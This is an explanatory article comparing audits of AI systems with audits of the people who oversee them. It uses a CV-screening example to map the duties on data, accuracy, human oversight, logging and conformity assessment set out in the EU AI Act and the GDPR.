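# Auditing AI systems and auditing the people who oversee them

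## What each audit examines

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system against legal, ethical or technical standards. Many of the systems that most need an audit only make recommendations, and a person decides. To find out whether those decisions are sound, an auditor can examine the system or the people whose job is to catch its mistakes. The two examinations require different evidence and skills, and a good result in one is weak evidence that the other would go well.

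Suppose a company uses a CV-screening system to help fill its vacancies. The system reads each application and recommends "invite" or "reject". A recruiter sees the recommendation beside the CV and makes the final decision. The software firm that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The hiring company, which uses the system under its own authority, is the *deployer*. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act. The Act lists recruitment among the uses that make a system *high-risk* and therefore subject to its main safety and rights requirements, including human oversight. The recruiter is therefore also an *overseer*, a person assigned to check the system's outputs, interpret them and override them if necessary. AlgoSoc's *Designing a 'fair' human-in-the-loop* (2025), a report on a workshop run by two Dutch doctoral researchers, points out that the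 user and the overseer are typically the same person when software supports a professional's decision.

A recruiter who departs from the recommendation makes an *override*. An override is correct if the recommendation was wrong and mistaken otherwise. The *joint decision* is the final decision after the recruiter accepts or overrides the recommendation, and it is the only one the applicant hears about.

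Recruiters can also go wrong by accepting too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a machine, as Article 14 of the Act puts it (European Commission, *Article 14*). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call this wording legally expedient but scientifically simplified. Psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a matter of attention, they write, and trace it to causes that include tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether anyone will hold the person to account. The bias is much older than current AI and is well documented in aviation. Its opposite is *algorithm aversion*, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. In the hiring company, automation bias lets wrong rejections through and algorithm aversion produces mistaken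 overrides, so an auditor assessing the quality of decisions has to look for both. The Act names only automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier read as a choice to tolerate human error more readily than a quiet transfer of decisions to machines.

### The two audits compared

A *system audit* uses an AI system's own outputs to examine its data, performance and statistical bias (systematic differences in how its outputs treat groups of people). An *oversight audit* examines the people assigned to oversee the system, their working conditions and what they do with its outputs. The AI Act does not use the term "oversight audit".

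The boundary between the two audits is easiest to see with the distinction that *AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) draws between the model, the system and the process. The European Data Protection Board, the body of Europe's data-protection authorities, commissioned this checklist. In the hiring company, the model is the trained algorithm that rates a CV. The system is all the technology around it, including the data feeds and the recruiter's screen. The process runs from the arrival of an application to the decision and its use. A system audit stops at the recommendation, before any recruiter has acted on it. If the auditor worked from the final list of invited candidates instead, they couldn't tell the system's errors from the recruiters'. The screen belongs to both audits because it is part of the system and also one of the recruiter's working conditions.

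| | System audit | Oversight audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The CV-screening system: data, performance, statistical bias | The recruiters, their working conditions and their use of the recommendations |
| Question asked | How often is the recommendation wrong, and for which applicants? | Can the recruiters catch a wrong recommendation, and do they? |
| Evidence | Datasets; the system's outputs before anyone has changed them | Staff and training records; caseloads; decision logs with times; observed behaviour |
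| Skills needed | Statistics, data science, knowledge of data protection and discrimination law | Psychology, experience with user studies, knowledge of recruiters' work |
| Typical failure to look for | A good average that hides a high error rate for one group | Training certificates and a right to override on paper, while wrong recommendations pass |
| How quickly a result goes out of date | At each new version; gradually, as applicants and jobs change | At each new version, and at any change of staff, caseload or screen; gradually, as recruiters lose practice |

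Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect that auditors can check an AI system's documentation, cybersecurity and output accuracy against defined standards and thresholds, much as they already do for other software. There is no equally clear standard for when an overseer "sufficiently" understands a system's limits. The paper describes two ways to audit oversight. An auditor can use a checklist (has the overseer received training, is there a stop button?), which is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work. Or the auditor can watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately, but this is expensive and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the empirical test where the checklist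 leaves doubt. Theirs is a position paper and reports no measurements. The contrast it draws between system audits and oversight audits is also one of degree, because system audits have unsettled standards too. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

Galdon Clavell's checklist shows that auditing practice still focuses more on the system than on the people who oversee it. The checklist covers data in detail, including whether the auditee has verified the sample size and the frequency of each feature. For human oversight, it mainly checks whether there are requirements for human operators and a procedure for human intervention. The hiring company could truthfully answer yes to such questions even if its recruiters accepted every recommendation. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), finds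 a similar imbalance in the law, which concentrates on the risks of the system and neglects the quality of the human decision. Levitina proposes treating person and algorithm as two components of a single decision and assessing both.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that watches over data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further. Oversight needs regular external audits, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), and these should cover human factors as well as technical performance. Its list of things to examine includes:

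- how far operators depend on the system's outputs;
- whether they see the output before or after forming a judgement of their own;
- whether the interface gives them enough time and information to intervene;
- whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge it.

The results of both audits can go out of date. A system's performance can decline after the audit as conditions come to differ from those in its training data, which is known as model drift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which using AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it, because they practise less and get little feedback on their own judgement. How often to repeat an oversight test is an open question, and Langer, Lazar and Baum mention system updates and changes of personnel as possible triggers. Oversight results probably need closer monitoring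 than system results, because a new software version comes with a number and a date, while a recruiter's caseload can double without appearing in any file that an auditor would normally request.

### Why one result does not imply the other

Even if an audit finds that a CV-screening system is accurate for every group, the recruiters overseeing it may introduce errors. They might override "invite" for applicants with career gaps or names they find hard to pronounce. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, especially where control mechanisms are insufficient. The risk grows with the system's accuracy, because recruiters have fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to overturn. An accurate system can also hide bad oversight, because recruiters who approve everything will look competent until an update or a new kind of vacancy makes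 the system worse.

Even if the recruiters are attentive, well trained and free to disagree, they may still pass on a statistical bias, because they see one application at a time. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study of oversight and fairness, distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness. *Individual fairness* means that people with the same attributes get similar predictions. *Group fairness* means that groups, such as women and men, get proportionally similar outcomes. A careful recruiter comparing two similar CVs might notice a breach of individual fairness, but could not see a breach of group fairness in any single CV.

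In a hypothetical hiring case from Laux and Ruschemeier, ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three of the women and four of the men. One more invitation to a woman would close the gap, so nobody could tell from these twenty people whether it reflects a pattern or chance. The same rates across thousands of applications would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but only someone with all the records can calculate them. Gaube and colleagues separate *real-time oversight*, in which a person corrects single outputs, from *systemic oversight*, in which someone monitors aggregate data over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. The recruiter provides real-time oversight. If the hiring company has assigned nobody to systemic oversight, the recruiter cannot make up for it by reviewing each application more carefully.

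Overseers can also miss a system's biases when they share them. Participants in the AlgoSoc workshop observed that two real systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare, seemed to reinforce the biases of the people supposed to check them. The developers had built the systems on those people's intuitions, so the outputs looked right. Two cases discussed at a workshop are weak evidence of how common this is, but it could plausibly happen in recruitment too, where a system trained on a company's past hiring decisions will tend to recommend the people its recruiters would have chosen anyway.

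Overseers can also do better than the system they oversee. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, examined decisions about which cases to investigate. Staff who worked with an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm would have produced alone. The figure for the algorithm alone is an estimate, because people made every decision in the trial. Even so, the finding means that an auditor cannot tell from a system's outputs alone whether the joint decisions show statistical bias.

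### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" can be confusing because it means different things in the two audits. Galdon Clavell notes that a bias is technically a deviation from a standard, which may even be desirable, but that in debates about AI the word has become an umbrella term for unfairness and discrimination. Her table of sources of bias lists "statistical bias" and "automation bias" as separate entries.

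Statistical bias is a property of a set of outputs. If the CV-screening system recommends "reject" more often for women than for equally suitable men, an analyst can find this in the data without studying the recruiters. Automation bias is a *cognitive* bias, a tendency in how people process information, and it can occur even when the system's outputs have no statistical bias. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that it is not a social bias like those concerning race or gender. A recruiter with no prejudice against women may still approve unjustified rejections of women because the recommendation came first and the recruiter was tired. The system's statistical bias then affects applicants through the recruiter's automation bias, without anyone intending to discriminate.

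Statistical bias and automation bias also need different evidence, and a single decision can rarely establish either. An auditor can test for statistical bias by examining more of the system's outputs. Examining more human decisions helps establish automation bias only if the auditor can tell whether people relied on the system or simply agreed with it. A recruiter who accepted a wrong rejection, for example, may have read the CV closely and reached the same conclusion independently.

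### What does not count as an oversight audit

An ordinary staff appraisal asks whether an employee does the job well by the employer's own measures. An oversight audit examines the measures as well as the people, because the measures may be the problem. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. An appraisal against those targets would have rated the fastest staff highest.

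Appraising employees separately can miss failures that arise between them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Levitina's proposals are closer to appraisal, with criteria for overseers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Competence belongs in an oversight audit, but judging character is more doubtful because it encourages the organisation to blame a recruiter for mistakes caused by a caseload that nobody could have handled.

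An auditor can tell from a log entry that someone clicked "approve", but not whether they spent ten minutes reading first or none. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, and the EDPS rightly treats the figure as a reason for questions. That rate may be excellent if the recommendations were nearly always right, but it would be alarming if a fifth of them were wrong, and an auditor can't tell which from the log alone. The log also doesn't record pressure on staff to follow the system. In Polish job centres that used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, advisers had formal authority to override its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

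Logs are more useful when their entries are more detailed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that time stamps can point to decisions made too quickly for any real reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require people to document why they agree with a system as well as why they disagree, and that they audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides the system, which makes approval the easier choice and leaves no evidence of how the person reached it.

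Finally, *human auditors who check a model* are carrying out a system audit, however many people take part. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards, so the assessment is of the system. A data scientist who tests the CV-screening system for errors learns nothing about the recruiters, and neither does a panel that rereads a sample of the system's recommendations by hand. But if the hiring company employs someone to watch rejection rates every month, that person is a systemic overseer, and an oversight audit should examine whether they would notice a bias and whether anyone would act on their warning.

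## Which articles of the EU AI Act each audit answers to

The AI Act has no chapter on auditing, so auditors have to work out which of the Act's duties each audit covers. The current version has been in force since 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amendments took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full. Older copies of the Act are out of date on several relevant points, including staff training, the use of sensitive data and when the duties apply.

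| Article | Duty | Who has the duty | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Good data; examination of the data for bias | Provider | System |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Provider | System |
| 14 | A design that people can oversee effectively | Provider | Oversight |
| 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Oversight |
| 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | Provider and deployer | Oversight |
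| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Provider | Both |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Provider | Both |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Provider | Both |
| 26(4) to (6) | Suitable input data, monitoring, storage of logs | Deployer | Both |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Both |
| 72 | Monitoring after the system is on the market | Provider | Both |

Article 4 already applies, but the other duties will have no practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply.

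### The system audit: Articles 10 and 15

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, tune and test a system. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*. They must also suit the people and setting the provider intends the system for. If the provider of the CV-screening system trained it on Irish applications and sells it in Portugal, an auditor should ask how the provider knows that it works on Portuguese ones. If developers write a system's rules by hand instead of training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data.

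Article 10(2) contains the duty to look for statistical bias. Point (f) requires the provider to examine the data sets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Both points concern data sets, but a system audit also examines outputs. A model can treat women worse than men even if its training data contain equal numbers of each, so an auditor who finds the Article 10 records in order still has to test the system's recommendations. Some of these tests need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, and a new Article 4a sets the conditions for using such data.

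Article 15 applies to the finished system, which must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. An auditor can then compare the declared accuracy with the measured accuracy. Deciding whether the declared accuracy is good enough is harder, because the Act sets no minimum. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act also lacks specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable.

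They illustrate the problem with a provider that sets its own fairness threshold, which requires the system to select each minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. In their example of ten women and ten men, the system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the threshold. The hiring company might still judge the selection fair, and the provider's threshold does not bind its overseers. The overseers have to consider EU non-discrimination law, under which courts have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics. An auditor who reports only whether the system meets the provider's threshold therefore does not establish whether the selection is lawful.

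Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn while in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In recruitment, this could happen if the system learned from recruiters' decisions. If a recruiter approved a wrong rejection, the system would learn to treat it as right and recommend more like it. To trace such a loop, an auditor needs the recruiters' decisions as well as the system's outputs.

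### The oversight audit: Articles 14, 26(2) and 4

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, although those people usually work for the deployer. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a warning when a CV has an unusual format. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejections. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

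Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" in the wording that the European Commission publishes:

- Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the CV-screening system misreads CVs with two columns, recruiters should know this and be able to notice when it happens.
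- Point (b) concerns awareness of automation bias. The provider can put a reminder on the screen, but a recruiter may know all about the tendency and still give in to it.
- Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 72 could be an estimated probability that the applicant is suitable or a rank among all applicants, and a recruiter who confuses the two may reject the wrong people.
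- Point (d) covers the decision not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A screen on which "approve" takes one click and "override" takes nine makes this possible in theory only.
- Under point (e), overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. In CV screening, a safe state could mean that open applications wait for a person and do not count as rejected.

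Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

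The word "separately" matters to an auditor. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches. If the second checker follows the first, the figure remains 20%. The auditor can't tell these cases apart from two signatures on a form, and so needs to find out whether the second checker could see the first one's answer.

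The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The hiring company can therefore choose which recruiters to assign and how to arrange their work, as long as those recruiters have the competence and authority to disagree with the system.

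Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly, and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. If a recruiter took a course and learned nothing, that does not prove the hiring company breached Article 4. But the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so the overseers of a high-risk system will still need the necessary competence, and an auditor should not accept a certificate from an Article 4 course as proof of it.

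### Articles that connect the two audits

Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular where these "persist despite the application of other requirements" for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight therefore deals mainly with the risks that remain after the provider has improved the system, so the results of a system audit should shape the oversight audit.

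Suppose a system audit finds that the CV-screening system wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants overall, but 15% of those with foreign degrees, and that the provider cannot reduce the 15% any further. The recruiters now have a specific risk to guard against, and an oversight audit should test them on applicants with foreign degrees. Without the system audit, the auditor would have to guess which errors to test. The wording also presupposes that the provider has met the other requirements, so a provider that knows how to remove a bias cannot keep it in the system and rely on recruiters to correct the results. The order of risk measures in Article 9(5) supports the same conclusion.

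Recruiters cannot see a gap between groups by looking at single CVs. If that gap is the remaining risk, the oversight measures have to include a systemic overseer who looks at the totals. Article 14 does not explicitly require this, but it is hard to see how oversight could otherwise be "effective" against that risk.

Both audits can also draw evidence from what several other articles require. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires it to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and oversight measures. A system auditor can test the figures in these instructions, and an oversight auditor can compare the working methods they describe with what recruiters actually do. The technical documentation contains more detail, including accuracy for specific groups of people.

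Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for an auditor of a hiring system who wants to know how the people hired turned out. The logs may also leave out the recruiters, because Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A provider of CV-screening software could argue that logs containing every recommendation but no final decisions comply, and an auditor could not calculate from them how often recruiters overrode the system. The hiring company should settle what the logs will record before it buys the system.

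Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the hiring company feeds the system badly scanned CVs, it is partly responsible for the resulting errors. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities.

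Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use so that it can correct problems quickly. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The provider needs to compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions. If it looked only at the decisions, it would miss system errors that recruiters corrected and attribute to the system any errors that recruiters added.

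Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A bank that scores loan applicants must therefore do this assessment, but an ordinary private company that screens CVs does not have to. Since the Digital Omnibus, deployers can reuse or refer to relevant parts of an impact assessment already made under data protection law.

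### Who checks compliance

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That section includes Articles 10, 14 and 15, so the assessment covers the data, the design for oversight and the accuracy. The competence of the recruiters who will use the system falls under Article 26, which is in Section 3, so the assessment does not cover it.

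For most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. Under *Article 43*, this applies to points 2 to 8 of the list, which include recruitment and credit scoring. Following the procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation against the requirements for the AI system. It then verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system on the market match the documentation.

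Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, may need assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that national authorities have designated to assess systems independently. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that has fully applied them may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If no such standards or equivalent specifications exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body.

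According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine the provider's technical documentation and can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. They can ask for further tests, and must carry out adequate tests themselves if they are dissatisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, they can gain access to the trained model and its parameters. After approval, they audit the provider periodically and may visit the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, but the procedure does not give them access to the deployer's offices.

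AI in products such as medical devices and toys goes through the assessment that the relevant product law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this reliance on other product laws does not adequately account for risks specific to AI. They work for the German Accreditation Body but write in a personal capacity. They also note a wider criticism among scholars that the private bodies that carry out conformity assessments have contracts with the providers they assess.

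A substantial modification of the system requires a new conformity assessment, but a change in the deployer's staffing does not. If the hiring company gave each recruiter twice as many applications, the existing assessment would remain valid, even though the recruiters might no longer have time to read the CVs. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other uses in points 2 to 8. This would make the check on the provider more independent, but it still wouldn't cover the recruiters.

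### Whether anyone must check the deployer's overseers

No article appears to require an independent check of how well a deployer's overseers perform. The closest is the assessment by a notified body, which examines compliance with Article 14, among other requirements. The body can order or carry out tests, so it could ask a group of users to work with the system and count the errors they catch. This would test the design's support for oversight with trial users, but it would reveal little about how well a tired recruiter at the hiring company oversees the system at the end of the week.

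The other candidate articles don't provide an independent check of overseers either. The deployer itself monitors the system under Article 26(5) and writes any impact assessment under Article 27, and the provider does the monitoring under Article 72. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) gives a second opinion on a match but doesn't measure how often either person is right.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a duty to test because Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether measures to raise awareness of automation bias had worked. The argument is persuasive, but it leads to tests by the provider, and perhaps the deployer, with no independent examiner. The Act therefore still doesn't require an independent examination of oversight, though an authority may examine a deployer's oversight if it chooses to. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that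 empirically testing a particular oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to prescribe anything so costly for every high-risk system.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, can demand documents, inspect premises and open investigations on their own initiative. Deployers must cooperate. Once Article 26 applies, an authority could ask the hiring company for its training records, caseloads and logs, then decide whether the recruiters had the necessary competence and support. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary.

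An authority may also learn about failed oversight from an incident. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If a fault in the CV-screening system led to unlawful discrimination because recruiters approved its recommendations, the hiring company would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. But discrimination can be reported only if someone notices it, and recruiters who approve every recommendation are unlikely to notice it.

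The Digital Omnibus has complicated enforcement for some systems. If one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and a CV-screening system that runs on it, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive power over that company as provider. The AI Office has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking, so a national authority would supervise a separate company that used the system for hiring. If that authority found that recruiters were careless, it might have to ask the AI Office how often the system was wrong.

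The penalty rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* set a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 26 or of providers' obligations for high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million. The Act does not set this maximum for Article 4, but member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act.

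The hiring company would be liable for assigning unsuitable or unsupported people to oversight, but a recruiter's wrong decision would not in itself be a breach. Proving a breach could be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier write that reconstructing the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much, and they expect cases to depend on psychologists who review the working conditions and records. A company that has tested its own recruiters would have much better evidence than such a review, whether or not the results helped its case.

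### Duties that do not match the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize how the Act divides duties between provider and deployer. Article 14(4)(b) makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hiring company that deploys the software controls recruiters' workload and breaks, most of their training, and whether anyone holds them to account. Article 26, which covers the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. They attribute the mismatch to the Act's origins in product safety law, which concentrates on whoever supplies the product.

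They also worry that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and simply add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. Awareness is a narrow goal, because a warning can raise it without changing behaviour, and other measures, such as a lighter caseload, can reduce automation bias without it. The focus on automation bias could even encourage providers to design systems that prompt too many overrides. Mistaken overrides would then harm both the deployer and the applicants whose rights they affected.

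They propose reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "competence, training and authority" that deployers must ensure under Article 26(2) should include awareness of it, at least where the deployer controls its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but courts don't have to accept it. They also propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the measures expected of companies can change as psychologists learn more.

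The criticism is fair as a reading of Article 14(4)(b), but the Act contains a partial remedy. Under Article 14(3)(b), the provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to implement, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. The software firm could therefore specify a limit on how many applications a recruiter reviews each day, for example 60. This would connect the provider's duty to caseload, a cause that only the deployer controls. But a provider has little commercial reason to set a limit, because customers buy CV-screening software to save recruiters' time and a competitor could leave the limit out. An oversight auditor should check whether the instructions contain such a limit, and should not treat its absence as evidence that the caseload is safe.

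### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

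If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This applies to deployers as well as providers, so a private company that keeps using an unchanged CV-screening system from 2027 may have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent overseers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. An auditor therefore needs to record when the system first went on the market and what has changed since.

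Providers may also argue that their system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, and providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. A software firm could claim that its system only makes recommendations and that a recruiter decides. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in protection here, because people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. Article 14, the Act's only provision on automation bias, would not apply to an exempted system.

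In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission considers that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The Commission may have since changed or finalised the draft, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts. Most CV-screening systems are high-risk under the Act itself, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work.

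### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but these come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. Article 22 seems not to apply to a company whose recruiters make the decisions.

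The EU's Court of Justice made this less certain in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people's creditworthiness, and banks used the scores to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, the test is whether the automated result was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

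The judgment does not imply a maximum approval rate, because a high rate alone cannot show whether recruiters read the CVs. According to the same paper, an outsider would find it almost impossible to prove that a person really made the decision. Time stamps and records of what recruiters decided before seeing the recommendation would help.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so the hiring company cannot wait until December 2027 to find out whether its recruiters actually make the decisions. If an oversight audit shows that they approve recommendations without reading the CVs, the company may already be making unlawful automated decisions. The company would normally be responsible under data protection law because it controls how the system processes applicants' data, which a firm that only supplies the software usually does not.

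## Choosing auditors, getting access and protecting the staff being tested

The CV-screening system's supplier holds the training data, technical documentation and test results, but it does not see how recruiters use the system when they are busy. The hiring company can observe its recruiters every day but usually has no access to the data behind the recommendations. Neither company can carry out both audits alone, so whoever commissions them has to settle early what the two will share with each other.

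### What provider and deployer need from each other

The Act covers only part of this exchange. It requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. The provider also writes fuller technical documentation, but this is for national authorities and notified bodies, and the deployer has no general right to see it.

Article 25 gives more to a company that becomes a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. In the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". An ordinary deployer gets none of this, but the list is a good model for a contract. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its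 own suppliers. If the software firm builds on another company's language model, their agreement must give the firm the information and access it needs to comply.

The hiring company therefore depends on its contract. In a briefing on the Digital Omnibus, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists testing, logging, model updates, failure modes and audit rights among the subjects that contracts will need to cover. For the two audits, the main items are these:

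| Who needs it | What they need | What the Act provides | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Error rates, overall and by group | Accuracy information in the instructions for use | Error counts, test dates and software version |
| Deployer | Recommendations as they stood before recruiters acted | Automatic logs | An export that pairs each recommendation with the final decision |
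| Deployer | A way to run test applications through the system | No specific right | A test account on the version in use |
| Deployer | Warning of updates | Information about changes the provider planned in advance | Notice of every update and what it changes |
| Provider | Final decisions and reasons for overrides | The deployer's duty to inform the provider "where relevant" | Regular override figures for each version |
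| Provider | Recruiters' caseloads and training | No specific right | A yearly description and permission to observe users |

The hiring company has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. A small customer may be offered only the standard contract, but if the terms of use allow it, it can still submit made-up applications through its ordinary account and record the recommendations. The provider rarely needs complete CVs in return. It can answer most of its questions from counts of overrides by job type and software version, which expose less of the applicants' data.

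### Who should carry out each audit

*AI Auditing under Labour Law* (Nowik, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, independent third-party audits and audits by public authorities. An internal team knows the records and can repeat an audit cheaply, but it is judging its own employer. Nowik reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, was among those worried about this conflict of interest when providers assess their own systems.

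An *outside firm* is more independent and can do either audit. But the company under audit pays the firm and may not hire it again after an unwelcome report. Nowik also questions whether smaller companies can get such audits.

A *notified body* checks the provider, not the hiring company's recruiters. According to Nowik, few organisations yet qualify to do this work for AI, and some hesitate to take it on. Under the Digital Omnibus, when a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider no longer picks its own examiner, though it still pays the body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly.

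A *public authority* has the strongest powers and the most independence, but a company cannot hire one. Nowik expects authorities with few qualified staff to focus at first on the most serious or prominent cases. For most companies, the realistic choice is between an internal team and an outside firm.

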